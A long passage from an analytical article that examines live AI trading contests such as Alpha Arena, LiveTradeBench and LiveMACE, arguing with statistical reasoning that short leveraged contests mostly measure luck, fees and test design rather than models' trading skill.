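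Wang measured how quickly this happens, using ten heavily reported stocks that included Nvidia, Tesla, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. In the first hour or so after news about earnings or company forecasts, the stock moved an average of 0.40 percent in the direction of the news, relative to the S&P 500 fund. A trader who bought or sold at that point and held until the next day's close would have made 0.41 percent after costs, but the margin of error was too wide to distinguish this from zero. Across all 56 stocks, the later gain was only 0.24 percent and was also not statistically significant. Some profit may remain after the first hour, but too little for Wang to detect in nearly a year of news.

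Alpha Arena's models could have traded within that first hour because their contracts trade day and night, but they had few chances to do so. Nvidia published its quarterly results on November 19, the evening before the contest officially started, and the other five companies had already reported theirs.

Similarly, Interactive Brokers cites evidence that stock returns are harder to predict where analysts and funds with quantitative skills are more active, and easier where brokerage closures have reduced access to them. The companies in Alpha Arena are among the most closely watched in the world, so even a good forecaster would have found little to exploit.

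But this explanation predicts an alpha near zero before costs. If prices already reflected everything, consistently bad picks would be as hard to make as good ones, since a trader could profit by doing the opposite. Wang's results fit this prediction fairly well, but Kimi's alpha of −77.8 in the Chinese study does not, and it is too large to explain by bad luck. Kimi must have tended to pick stocks that later did badly, which is the kind of mistake Azhang describes.

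The Alpha Arena models probably had little or no edge in six heavily traded US stocks because the information they used was already in the prices, and poor judgement of signals may have added to their losses. Secret trading methods might have helped, but the evidence can be explained without supposing that such methods exist.

### Better results on company earnings

Models do better when asked to predict a company's results rather than its share price. Intelligent Alpha, Doug Clinton's firm, tests ten models on this task. Business Standard reports that the models receive company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts of earnings calls and economic data, and can make up to ten web searches. In the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 percent of the time, the best result so far. Clinton said that the models tend to improve with each release.

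The 68 percent score is hard to judge without knowing how well a simple guess would have done. Large US companies beat analysts' earnings forecasts about three quarters of the time, so if the task was to predict whether a company would beat its forecast, answering "yes" every time would probably have scored higher. The score is also the best among ten models, and some of them would do well in any one quarter by luck. Intelligent Alpha runs a fund driven by LLMs, so it benefits if people believe that models can forecast.

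Independent researchers found a smaller advantage with a much older model. The Star-Telegram reported that Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev of the University of Chicago used GPT-4 to predict changes in companies' earnings from their financial statements. It was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 57 percent for human analysts.

Earnings are easier to predict than share prices partly because forecasts don't change them, whereas share prices go up as soon as investors expect profits to rise. A model that correctly predicts a 10 percent rise in profit can still lose money on the shares if investors had expected 15 percent. To make money, it has to use information about the company that other investors have missed, and trade before they notice it.

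## How much two weeks of trading can show

People have concluded from the contest that the models lost money as a group and that some of them, especially Grok 4.20, trade better than others. The evidence for the first conclusion is much stronger. Both need checking against chance, because a trader with no skill can win or lose a lot in two weeks at high leverage.

### Six profitable accounts in 32

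If each of the 32 accounts had an even chance of making a profit, independent of the others, the chance of six or fewer making one would be 0.03 percent, or about 1 in 3,700. Of the 4.3 billion possible sets of results, 1,149,017 have six or fewer profitable accounts.

Traders with no forecasting ability have a less than even chance of making a profit at high leverage, because price swings push the typical account below its starting balance and fees push it down further. The table shows the effect on such traders when they hold a leverage of 10 for nine trading days. The fee of 15 percent is the average for the New Baseline accounts.

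| Assumption | Chance that an account makes a profit | Expected profits in 32 accounts | Chance of 6 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 50% | 16 | 0.03% |
| Daily volatility of 1.5%, no fees | 41% | 13 | 0.7% |
| Daily volatility of 3%, no fees | 33% | 10 | 6% |
| Daily volatility of 1.5%, fees of 15% | 28% | 9 | 17% |

With fees included, six profitable accounts is slightly fewer than we would expect from unskilled traders, but not remarkably few. The count is good evidence that most accounts lose money when they trade this way, but it is not evidence that the models picked worse trades than a random trader would have with the same leverage and fees.

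The 32 accounts were also not independent of one another, because they all traded in the same two weeks and chose from the same few contracts, and each of the eight models ran four accounts.

The effect on the coin-toss figure depends on the correlation between accounts, which is 0 if one account's profit gives no information about another's and 1 if they always win or lose together. With even odds and an average correlation of 0.1, the chance of six or fewer accounts making a profit rises from 0.03 percent to about 5 percent. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about 12 percent.

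Nobody has published the actual correlation. Lu recorded weekly balances for four accounts, two of DeepSeek's and two of Grok 4.20's. In each of the four weeks from November 12, at least three of them moved in the same direction. Four unconnected accounts would do that in all four weeks about 15 percent of the time, so these records don't establish whether the accounts were correlated.

A simpler check is to count models instead of accounts. Only Grok 4.20 made money over its four accounts combined. If each model had an even chance of making money, the chance that no more than one of the eight would is 9 in 256, or 3.5 percent. This calculation no longer treats accounts run by the same model as independent, but it still treats the models as independent even though they all traded during the same two weeks.

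The stronger reason to believe the first conclusion is that much of the loss did not depend on luck. Fees probably made up around 40 percent of it, and a model that trades as much for another two weeks at the same rates will pay similar fees, whichever way prices move. The rest could easily have been smaller or larger.

### The best of 32 accounts

In a contest with many entrants, the winner's result looks impressive even if nobody has any skill. If 32 equally unskilled accounts have returns that follow a bell curve, the best return is, on average, about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely returns are spread around their mean.

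Grok 4.20's best account gained 34.6 percent, while the average account lost about 33 percent, a gap of about 68 percentage points. The 17 published results have a standard deviation of 28 points. If the other 15 accounts varied as much around their own, lower average, the standard deviation for all 32 is about 32 points. That would put Grok's account 2.1 standard deviations above the average, almost exactly where the luckiest of 32 unskilled traders would be expected to finish.

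The unpublished results could change that figure, but not enough to rule out luck. If those 15 accounts all lost the same amount, the spread would be as small as possible and Grok would be 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The best of 32 unskilled accounts would still do at least that well about 15 percent of the time. Leveraged returns also don't follow a bell curve, because an account can gain more than 100 percent but can't lose much more than that. Lucky winners therefore tend to finish further ahead than they would under a bell curve.

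This calculation uses mid-December balances because nobody has published an average for the whole field at the official close. The winners also depended on the date. Voloskovets described an undated leaderboard on which a Gemini 3 Pro account was in profit with $10,503. That account was not among the six winners in mid-December.

Grok 4.20's four accounts together are better evidence in its favor than its best account alone, because all four were in profit in Smith's list. If six of the 32 accounts were picked at random to be profitable, the chance that they would include all four of some model's accounts is about 1 in 300. However, two of Grok's four gains were under 2 percent, and at 9 times leverage, a price move of about 0.2 percent would have erased either one.

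Grok's average return across its four accounts does not depend on such narrow margins. On December 11, it was 11.4 percent, about 45 points above the field's average. If a model's four accounts performed independently, their average would vary half as much as a single account's return, or by about 16 points. The best of eight unskilled models would then match Grok's lead only about 2 percent of the time.

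But a model is likely to trade in a similar way in all its accounts, so a habit that happens to suit one two-week period can help all four. With a correlation of 0.3 between a model's accounts, the 2 percent chance rises to about one in six. The results are therefore some evidence that Grok 4.20 traded better than the typical entrant, but much weaker evidence that it could make money reliably, since three of its four accounts gained only 2 percent on average.

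### How a random trader would have done

The bell-curve calculation relies on assumptions about how returns vary. In *Zero alpha*, Magnus Ross avoided most of them by simulating random trading in Season 1. The simulated trading matched the mid-contest leader about 10 percent of the time. Researchers often call a result significant only if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time, so even that early lead was weak evidence of skill.

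That 10 percent chance applies to one trader chosen in advance. Among 32 independent random traders, at least one would do that well 97 percent of the time.

The leaders had fallen back by the time Ross published on November 14. He wrote that nobody needed a simulation to see that the models were not fit to manage savings.

Ross also tried to forecast the final standings. On October 31, three days before the contest closed, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that Grok 4 would be the biggest loser at about 1 percent. His simple statistical model put it at about 9 percent, so he bet a dollar on Grok and lost it when GPT-5 finished last. A single two-week contest is too little evidence to show which estimate was better or which AI model trades best.

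Journalists drew conclusions from the standings even earlier. Little more than a week into Season 1, Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* contrasted Western models that had lost 80 percent of their capital with the two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, which were in profit. Those two finished first and second, but if every order of finish were equally likely, any two particular models out of six would have a 1 in 15 chance of taking the top two places.

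The stock round produced the opposite pattern. Among the five models with published averages, the two American ones ranked above the three Chinese ones. Concluding from that round alone that American models were better traders would be about as justified as concluding the opposite from the earlier round.

### The same model, run twice

Luck in trading comes partly from the market and partly from the model's inconsistency. Wang measured the inconsistency by running models more than once through the same historical markets. In 54 pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed, the two runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The seed is a number that sets the stocks' code names when their real names are hidden.

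The code names were probably not the cause. When Wang repeated 24 runs with the same seed, after small changes to the software, the returns differed from the originals by 5.4 points on average. That is more than half the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst of the six models in the 2026 period.

Wang's models traded for most of a year, without leverage, and kept about half their money in cash. Alpha Arena's models traded for a much shorter time but with roughly 18 times as much exposure. Random gaps between accounts grow in proportion to exposure and to the square root of time, so the same instability would put two identical Alpha Arena accounts about 18 points apart after nine trading days. This estimate is rough because the assets and the frequency of decisions were different. But GPT-5.1's loss in Monk Mode and its gain in Max Leverage were 21 points apart, close to the gap that two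 runs under the same instructions might have produced.

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) found that models produced completely different sequences of trades from the same market data even when their temperature was set to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at zero a model should always choose the most likely one. Alpha Arena used the default settings, which normally leave some randomness in.

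Zhang and colleagues also saw models buy immediately after selling and sell immediately after buying. Prompts that required a minimum holding time, imposed a waiting period or listed earlier trades did not fully stop this. They give three reasons:

- A model judges each prompt afresh and has no built-in memory of what it has just done.
- Prices change smoothly, but the model must choose between buying, holding and selling, so a tiny change in an indicator can reverse its decision.
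- The model picks the label that best fits the current market instead of planning for the long-term return after costs.

The first reason may explain less in Alpha Arena, where the harness showed each model its open positions and exit plans. Under those conditions, Claude held its bitcoin position through 443 evaluations, so frequent reversals are not inevitable. The second reason applies more directly, because a model that rates buying and waiting about equally may do either, and with 9x leverage the two choices lead to very different balances.

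### How long a reliable test would take

Even a perfectly consistent model would need a long test, because market luck would still affect its results. The Sharpe ratio can be used to estimate how long. After T years of trading, the estimate of a trader's annual Sharpe ratio has a typical error of about 1/√T, so the 95 percent interval around it is about 3.9/√T wide.

For one year, the interval is 3.9 units wide. Wang repeatedly resampled the daily returns from 26 runs of roughly a year each and found the same median width. The US stock market's long-run ratio is around 0.4 or 0.5, so a ratio of 1 would be very good. But an interval of that width centred on 1 runs from about −1 to 3, so the trader could be excellent or steadily losing money.

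With two weeks of trading, the confidence interval for an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 20 units wide. A trader with a true ratio of 1 would need nearly four years of results before that ratio was likely to be distinguishable from zero.

The same formula shows how often the better trader would win a short contest. Suppose one model has a true Sharpe ratio of 2, which few professional funds sustain, and the other has no skill. If they trade independently at the same volatility for two weeks, the skilled one finishes ahead only about 60 percent of the time.

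Leverage magnifies the effects of luck as much as those of skill, so two weeks of trading at 10x leverage show no more about forecasting ability than two weeks without it. Leverage therefore doesn't provide the faster feedback that Nof1 hoped for.

Running more accounts would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the model's own randomness. If Nof1 ran 100 identical Grok accounts over the same two weeks, their average would show very precisely how Grok trades in that period, but all 100 would face the same earnings reports and price movements. To find out whether Grok does well in other conditions, Nof1 would have to run it in other periods.

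Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle and co-founded the data company YipitData, also considers most such contests too short and too noisy to support firm conclusions, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). ThinkAdvisor suggests that they may be short because the models mostly lose money. That would also bias the results, since organisers who stop after heavy losses never see whether the accounts recover.

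Nof1 said much the same of its first season, writing that "statistical power is limited and early standings can move". Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. Nof1 also said it did not intend to name a permanent best trading model from a single run, and promised more statistical rigour later. The stock round had more accounts but did not run longer than Season 1. Sina reports that Nof1 plans longer rounds.

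### Why contests don't simply use old prices

Testing on historical data would solve the problem of a short trial. A researcher can run a model through ten years of prices in a few days, and repeat the test as often as the budget allows. Contests such as Alpha Arena use live trading instead to avoid look-ahead bias, since a model's training data may include what happened next.

To test how much models remember, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, with no data in the prompt. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always giving the more common answer. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

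| Model | Rank correlation for stock moves in 2022 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 |

A historical test could therefore favour models with better memories over models with better judgement. Klement cites a study in which models forecast inflation much less accurately outside the period their training covered.

Memory did not help the models much in Wang's trading test, however. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when it saw the stocks' real names. Across 43 pairs of runs, models that saw names and dates earned 1.3 points more than those that did not, mainly because they were more exposed to the market. The size of the risk from memory depends on the task, so researchers have to measure it each time.

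### Errors in the test itself

The software that runs a backtest, a test on historical data, can also give a strategy information from the future. Companies often publish results after the market closes at 4 p.m. If the software matches news to prices by date alone, it pairs a report published at 4:05 with the 4:00 closing price, and the strategy can act on the report by buying at a price set before it came out.

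Wang showed the effect with a rule that needs no AI. The rule is to buy a stock for one day after news that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and to sell short after the opposite kind of news. The results are in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

| How the test handles headlines | Trades | Average result per trade |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by date, traded at the close | 444 | +32.0 |
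| Matched by publication time, traded at the next open | 458 | −6.7 |

On a $10,000 position, the rule seems to make $32 per trade when the headlines have the wrong times, but it loses about $7 when the times are correct. Nearly all the difference comes from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. The rule seemed to earn 103 basis points on each of these with the wrong times, but it lost 8.3 basis points with the correct ones.

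Wang also let two language models see the evening's headlines too early. Their decisions about the affected stocks beat the market by 0.53 percent over five days when measured from the close, but the advantage was zero when measured from the next morning's open, the first price they could have traded at. The 0.53 percent was not statistically significant, so the models made less use of the leak than the simple rule did.

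Such leaks are easy to miss. Wang's software checks for them by replacing every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones. If any of the model's inputs from before that day change, those inputs contain future data. Wang tested this check on 48 planted leaks. It missed 12 because the chosen days were not days when the model made a decision, and it caught all 48 after Wang moved the checks to decision days.

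The choice of stocks can also introduce hindsight. Wang's 56 stocks belong to some of today's largest US companies, so the list leaves out companies that were large in 2020 but have since shrunk. An equal investment in all 56 would have gained 40.1 percent in 2020 without a model making any decisions, compared with 17.2 percent for an S&P 500 fund.

### What a live test gives up

None of these errors can occur in a live contest, because tomorrow's prices and news do not exist yet. Live results are therefore much better evidence than any backtest that a model made money without hindsight, though Nof1 could have made other mistakes with the data it sent.

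A live contest cannot be rerun under the same market conditions. A model released in 2026 cannot enter the contest of November 2025, and if it trades in a later round, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the model and how much from the market. Zhang and colleagues call this a reproducibility crisis and name Alpha Arena among the live tests it affects. They consider results from a single live run statistically unreliable, partly because the models are also unstable.

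Repeating the contest over new two-week periods is possible but expensive. One round lost more than $100,000, and Sina notes that trial and error with real money is far too costly for the huge number of repetitions common in AI training.

A partial solution is to record everything the models see during a live round and replay it later for other models. This works only for models whose training data ends before the round. Of the six that Wang tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2 3B meet this condition for Season 1.5. The other three models' training data extends into 2026 and may include reports of how the stocks moved. As developers release newer models, fewer of those in use will meet the condition.

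Zhang and colleagues remove part of the randomness in another way. In their benchmark, the model writes a trading strategy as computer code, and software runs the code on historical prices. The same code always makes the same trades, so the model's inconsistency affects only the code it writes. But the benchmark measures how well a model designs a strategy, and the model could still write rules that fit a period it remembers.

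Repeated historical tests, with controls for memory and correct publication times, are better for ranking models, while a live test is better for finding out whether a complete system survives real fees, thin markets and orders that fill at worse prices than expected. Alpha Arena's heavy losses are therefore useful evidence of how such systems cope with live trading, but its leaderboard is mostly poor evidence of which models are better.

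## How other live trading contests came out

Jim Moran's blog, Flat Circle, tracked 11 contests in which AI models traded in live markets. ThinkAdvisor reports that at least one model made money in each contest, but the median model did so in only two.

The fact that at least one model made money in every contest is little evidence of skill. Suppose each of eight models has a 28 percent chance of making a profit, the earlier estimate for an unskilled trader with Alpha Arena's leverage and fees. At least one of the eight will then make money 93 percent of the time, and there is a 44 percent chance that this happens in 11 contests in a row. The median results are stronger evidence that the typical model tends to lose money. If the median model were as likely to gain as to lose, two or fewer profitable medians in 11 contests would occur only about 3 percent of the time. The evidence is somewhat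 weaker than that figure suggests, because contests that ran at the same time faced the same markets.

ThinkAdvisor takes the count to show that most models struggled to beat the market, but the count measures only whether they made a profit. A model that loses money can still beat an index fund when prices fall. The count also combines contests with very different rules, so it can't show what caused the losses. Contests with published methods are more useful for finding the cause.

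### Four more contests

Agent Market Arena tests agents, each combining a language model with a program that organises its work. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) paired four such programs with five models. Once a day, each pairing chose to buy, sell or hold each of four assets: Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. The money was imaginary, and AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets* points out that the contest ignores transaction costs.

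*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models imaginary money to divide among 15 large US stocks and cash over 50 trading days. In a separate test, the models bet on ten questions on the prediction market Polymarket. They could not borrow and paid no fees.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (July 2026) reported the first results of Agentic Trader, a currency-trading contest at the University of Hong Kong. Ten leading models had traded under identical conditions for six weeks.

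LiveMACE, the source of the memory comparison above, covered 17 US stocks and six cryptocurrencies, and its five models made decisions every four hours. Zhao and colleagues used a basic set-up and four others that each added either a large collection of tools, a memory, trading rules, or a team of specialised agents.

| Contest | Period | Money | Highest leverage allowed | Trading costs | Result | Return from holding the market |
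|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, US tech stocks | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | Real | 20 | Exchange fees | 6 of 32 accounts up, total down about a third | +3% (S&P 500) |
| Agent Market Arena, two stocks and two cryptocurrencies | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Imaginary | None | None | 35 of 80 results up, average +1.6% | +14.8% (equal amounts of all four) |
| LiveTradeBench, US stocks | Aug.–Oct. 2025 | Imaginary | None | None | 21 of 21 models up, median +3.6% | About +5% (S&P 500) |
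| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Aug.–Oct. 2025 | Imaginary | None | None | 4 of 21 models up, median −22.4% | – |
| Agentic Trader, currencies | Six weeks in 2026 | – | – | – | Mixed | – |
| LiveMACE, stocks and cryptocurrencies | Apr.–May 2026 | Imaginary | 10 in crypto, none in stocks | About 0.15% per trade | 21 of 23 accounts up, median +3.5% | Positive |

### The same models with less leverage

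Six models that traded in Alpha Arena also took part in LiveTradeBench's stock test or in LiveMACE.

| Model | Alpha Arena, Season 1 | Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 average | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −63% | – | +5.3% (LiveTradeBench) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | – | +2.0% (LiveTradeBench) |
| Grok 4 | −45% | – | +4.3% (LiveTradeBench) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% | −40.6% | +2.5% (LiveTradeBench) |
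| Qwen3-Max | +22% | −40.5% | +0.3% to +6.8% (LiveMACE) |
| Grok 4.20 | – | +11.4% | −2.1% to +7.8% (LiveMACE) |

Results in the other tests were much closer together than in Season 1, where the best and worst models finished 85 percentage points apart. All 21 models in LiveTradeBench's stock test finished within 5 points of each other. LiveMACE's accounts seem to have used little leverage, even though the basic instructions allowed up to 10 times leverage in cryptocurrency. In the set-up with trading rules, no account fell more than 6 percent from its peak.

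Leverage explains why Alpha Arena's losses were so large, but not why the models lost money, because it also multiplies gains. With ninefold leverage, LiveTradeBench's median gain of 3.6 percent would have been roughly 32 percent, before costs and the effect of price swings. Its models could only own shares or cash, and share prices were rising. Alpha Arena's models could also go short, and their New Baseline positions would have lost money even without leverage and fees.

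### Losses without leverage or fees

The Polymarket results show that models can lose heavily without borrowing or paying fees. Seventeen of the 21 models lost money, and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking lost the most, 58 percent.

A Polymarket contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price works as an estimate of the event's probability. If the price falls from 20 cents to 15 cents, the estimate drops by only 5 percentage points, but the holder loses a quarter of the money. These contracts can therefore swing as much as a leveraged stock position. The median Polymarket account had an annual volatility of 65 percent, about six times that of the median stock account.

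By the growth formula used earlier, swings of that size would cost the typical account only about 4 percent over the test. The median account lost 22 percent, so most of the loss came from contracts that moved against the models. Poor judgement is a plausible cause, but so is shared bad luck, because all 21 models chose from the same ten questions and often made the same bets.

One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would agree to a ceasefire in 2025. On October 13, after two news stories about the war, most models switched from "no" to "yes", but Yu and colleagues report that the price hardly moved and the switch made no profit. Four days later, after news that Ukraine's president had visited the White House, most models bought more "yes" contracts, and this time the price rose. The models had treated both sets of headlines as good news for a ceasefire, which fits Azhang's complaint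 that models misjudge how much a piece of information matters, though one question is a small sample.

Moran told Bloomberg that the contests put models at a disadvantage because the models have little access to proprietary research and their orders execute badly. The Polymarket simulation filled every order at the quoted price, so poor execution can't explain the losses there, and real orders would probably have done worse.

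### How the models compared with holding the market

Only 23 of the 80 results reported by Qian and colleagues beat buying and holding the same asset, which contradicts their conclusion that LLM agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies in live environments". Tesla's shares rose 47 percent, and none of the 20 pairings of model and program matched that. The best, GPT-4.1 in a program called InvestorAgent, gained 41 percent. The agents beat buy-and-hold most often on BioMarin, whose shares fell 7 percent.

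The scoring may have made the agents look worse than they were. Qian and colleagues describe "hold" as keeping the current position, but their formula gives a return of zero for any day on which an agent chooses it. An agent that bought Tesla and then held it for a month would be credited with only the first day's return. The results seem to follow the formula. One bitcoin account gained 0.44 percent with almost no volatility, which fits one day's return and zero on every other day. The gap between the agents' average return of 1.6 percent and the 14.8 percent from holding all four assets is therefore partly due to the scoring.

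LiveTradeBench gives a fairer comparison for stocks. Only four of the 21 models returned more than 5 percent, roughly the S&P 500's gain over the same dates. The comparison isn't exact because the models chose from 15 stocks, but it suggests that most would have earned more by holding an index fund.

Holding cash was one reason. On October 10, when Tesla fell more than 5 percent and Amazon and Nvidia more than 4 percent, all 21 models lost money. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least because it had moved money into cash beforehand. But over the whole test it had the second-lowest return, because its cash earned nothing while shares rose. Wang's models had the same problem in rising markets.

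Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models timed their trades well by calculating what each would have earned if its decisions had taken effect several days late. A two-day delay improved stock returns by 0.03 percent, while delays on Polymarket reduced returns by about 2 percent. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not act randomly. That is reasonable for Polymarket, but the models' timing seems to have added nothing in stocks.

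Most actively managed funds also trail the market. The models' results in LiveTradeBench's stock test were much closer to those of mediocre fund managers than to those of the Alpha Arena accounts.

Currencies have no equivalent of an index fund, because one currency can rise only against another. A trader without skill should roughly break even before costs, so results in the Hong Kong contest depend less on a rising market. Jiang, Li and colleagues report in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* that Qwen, Kimi and ByteDance's Seed had the best returns. GLM and GPT roughly broke even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had larger losses. With three models ahead, two level and three behind, the results look much like what chance would produce if costs were low.

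### Whether frequent trading caused the losses

Models lost money even when they did not trade often. The models on Polymarket and the pairings in Agent Market Arena made one decision a day and paid no fees. More than half of the pairings' results were negative.

Jiang and colleagues found that the models that traded more often in the currency contest did not necessarily earn higher returns.

LiveMACE suggests that active trading does little harm when the trades are small and cheap. In the set-up with trading rules, Zhao and colleagues told the models they would lose points for holding in two or more consecutive rounds. Like Nof1's experimental limit on holding, this gave the models a reason to trade even when they had no good idea. All five accounts still gained between 3.1 and 5.8 percent.

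The same rules limited each order to 20 percent of the account and put the cost of a trade at about 0.15 percent of its value, so an unnecessary trade would cost at most about 0.03 percent of the account. In Alpha Arena, opening a position worth ten times the account at trade.xyz's upper standard rate cost 0.9 percent of the account, or 30 times as much.

A fault in the software can also cause overtrading. In LiveMACE, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed an order and then checked its account, but the simulator had not yet updated the positions there. Gemini treated the order as delayed and placed it again several times. Zhao and colleagues discarded the whole run, which is one reason LiveMACE has 23 results instead of 25. Discarding the run was reasonable in a test of models, but an investor using real money could not have discarded the trades.

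### Does the agent's design matter more than the model?

Qian and colleagues mainly found that the program around a model, called a harness, affects its results more than the choice of model does. If so, Nof1's harness could have influenced Alpha Arena's outcome more than the differences between Claude, Grok and Qwen.

GPT-4.1's results on Tesla support the claim. It gained 41 percent in InvestorAgent but lost 39 percent in TradeAgent, a program where several specialised agents debate each trade. But the choice of model also made a large difference within TradeAgent, as Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 22 percent on the same stock.

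Much of the apparent support comes from a third program, HedgeFundAgent. On each of the four assets, its results were identical to two decimal places with all five models. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to the program's structure, in which 16 specialised agents report to two managers. That structure could reduce the differences between models, but it is very unlikely to eliminate them over two months of daily decisions. More likely, the models' answers had no effect on the trades, or the researchers recorded one run five times.

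Without HedgeFundAgent, the evidence is mixed. For Tesla and ether, the averages of the three remaining programs differed more than those of the five models, but for BioMarin and bitcoin they differed less.

In LiveMACE, average returns ranged from 1.4 to 5.8 percent across the five set-ups and from 2.4 to 4.6 percent across the five models. Design therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of model, but two of the 25 combinations of set-up and model are missing. In the three set-ups with results for every model, the two ranges are almost equal, at about 3 percentage points each. Grok 4.20 had both the best and the worst of the 23 results, gaining 7.8 percent with the large collection of tools and losing 2.1 percent in the basic set-up.

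Both contests suggest that design matters, but neither shows that it matters more than the model. They ran each combination only once, so chance could explain many of the differences.

### Whether newer models did better

In LiveTradeBench, newer models did not consistently beat older ones from the same company. In stock trading, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5, and Qwen2.5 beat two versions of Qwen3, but Grok 4 beat Grok 3. On Polymarket, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained 21 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost 40 percent.

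Yu and colleagues also compared returns with scores on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. The rank correlation was 0.05 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. With 21 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.38 about 9 percent of the time. General ability did not ensure good trading, but the results don't show that it made trading worse.

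Those models are now more than a year old. The newest models in LiveMACE, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in early 2026, and all nine of their accounts made money. So did all five accounts of the older Qwen3-Max. In the three set-ups that every model completed, Qwen gained an average of 3.9 percent, GPT-5.4 gained 3.7 percent and Gemini gained 3.0 percent. These differences are too small to show any effect of a model's age.

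No model family won consistently across the contests, so a win in one gave investors little reason to expect the same model to do well in the next. Qwen, which had fallen from first place between Alpha Arena's two rounds, was among the leaders in the currency contest. GPT-4.1 had the best return in LiveTradeBench's stock test but lost 34 percent on Polymarket.

### Who runs the contests

ThinkAdvisor reports that individuals or startups run many of the public contests and use them to launch other products. These organisers can benefit from the publicity whether the models win or lose, as Nof1's sales argument shows.

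Academic researchers ran or helped to run the other four contests in the table, and most of them have less commercial interest in the results. Their methods are also easier to check. Readers can spot the overstatement about beating buy-and-hold only because Qian and colleagues published the return of every pairing. But these contests were also short, lasting between one month and a little over two. The Qian and Jiang teams describe their contests as continuing, so those contests may eventually provide the longer records that Alpha Arena lacks.

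## Tools, rules and human supervision as remedies

Alpha Arena tested whether a model could trade "with minimal guidance", as Nof1 put it. A model that loses money under those conditions might still do well with better tools. Azhang says models need a very sophisticated harness and data platform to have even a chance. Moran told Bloomberg that an agent from one of these contests "should perform better" in a high-end hedge fund.

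Neither man promises a profit. An agent that loses 10 percent instead of 40 has improved, but its owner would still have done better with an index fund.

### Would a better harness be enough?

After Season 1, ForkLog quoted Azhang as saying that Nof1 had intentionally put the models in a difficult position. He said that LLMs handle long series of numbers badly, and that Nof1 had given them only numbers and allowed them few assets and few actions. These limits are a good reason not to judge what models can do by Season 1 alone, but the accounts did no better in the stock round, when the models also had news and memory.

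The evidence is most encouraging for web search. In Chen and Pu's study, the model did its own web searches, and the 20 stocks it rated highest beat the market. A large set of tools may also help, as it seemed to for Grok 4.20 in LiveMACE.

Giving models more news is a less promising remedy. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna six headlines per stock instead of three and found no measurable change in its return. The account's largest fall from a peak was 4.5 percentage points smaller on average, but this may be chance, since removing the headlines altogether did not measurably change the largest fall.

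Nof1's contest offers little support for longer reasoning as a remedy. Qwen3-Max won Season 1 as the only model without the highest reasoning setting. One result proves little, but it gives no reason to think the other five lost because they reasoned too little.

Better tools would fix some mistakes, such as arithmetic errors, but a calculator can't predict whether the price will reach its target.

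### What a hedge fund could add

A hedge fund could supply what Moran finds missing from the contests, which is private research and better execution.

Some evidence suggests that cheaper trading would help. The seven Monk Mode accounts with known fees made a small combined profit before fees and a loss after them. Wang also had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the tone of headlines and compared the ratings with the next day's returns. The rank correlation was only 0.021 but statistically significant. The ratings changed so quickly that a portfolio following them would have replaced 82 percent of its top-ranked stocks every day. A cost of 0.027 percent per purchase or sale would have wiped out the difference in returns between the highest-rated and lowest-rated stocks. The upper standard rate at trade.xyz is more than three times that. A fund with lower costs might keep part of the difference, but the gain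 would be small.

The value of private research is harder to judge. Wang, whose agents saw only public prices and news, describes an agent built around proprietary data or a tested signal as a different kind of system. Such an agent might well make money, but the profit could come from the data, and a conventional trading program given the same data might earn just as much. A fund would have to run both to find out what the agent adds.

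### Season 2 and its investors

According to Business Standard, Nof1 plans to let the models in Season 2 search the web, think for longer, use more data sources and take several steps before making a decision. Sina reported on November 27, 2026, almost a year after the stock round closed, that Season 2 had not yet started.

The new round may not test Azhang's claim very well. SUI Group says that Nof1 is developing its own models for it, and Sina expects the round to concentrate on those instead of the well-known models from earlier seasons. If one of Nof1's models then made money with web search and longer reasoning, the improvement could come from the model, the search, the reasoning or a more favorable market. The result would not show that Claude or GPT could do the same with a better harness. Nof1 would also be evaluating its own models in a contest it runs.

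Some of the planned controls would help. Sina reports that Nof1 intends to compare the models with buying and holding and with a simple momentum strategy, which buys what has recently risen. It also plans to test the same model with different amounts of reasoning. If Nof1 publishes those comparisons, outsiders will be able to learn much more from Season 2 than from the first two rounds.

Nof1 has raised money based on its explanation for the losses. In May 2026, SUI Group and the London hedge fund Karatage led a $15 million investment in the company. SUI Group, a listed company that holds the cryptocurrency SUI, hopes to use Nof1's models to earn a return on its treasury.

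The two lead investors are more closely connected than readers might think from the announcement's headline. Karatage owns 5.63 percent of SUI Group, and its two founders are SUI Group's chairman and chief investment officer. SUI Group says its independent directors reviewed and approved the investment.

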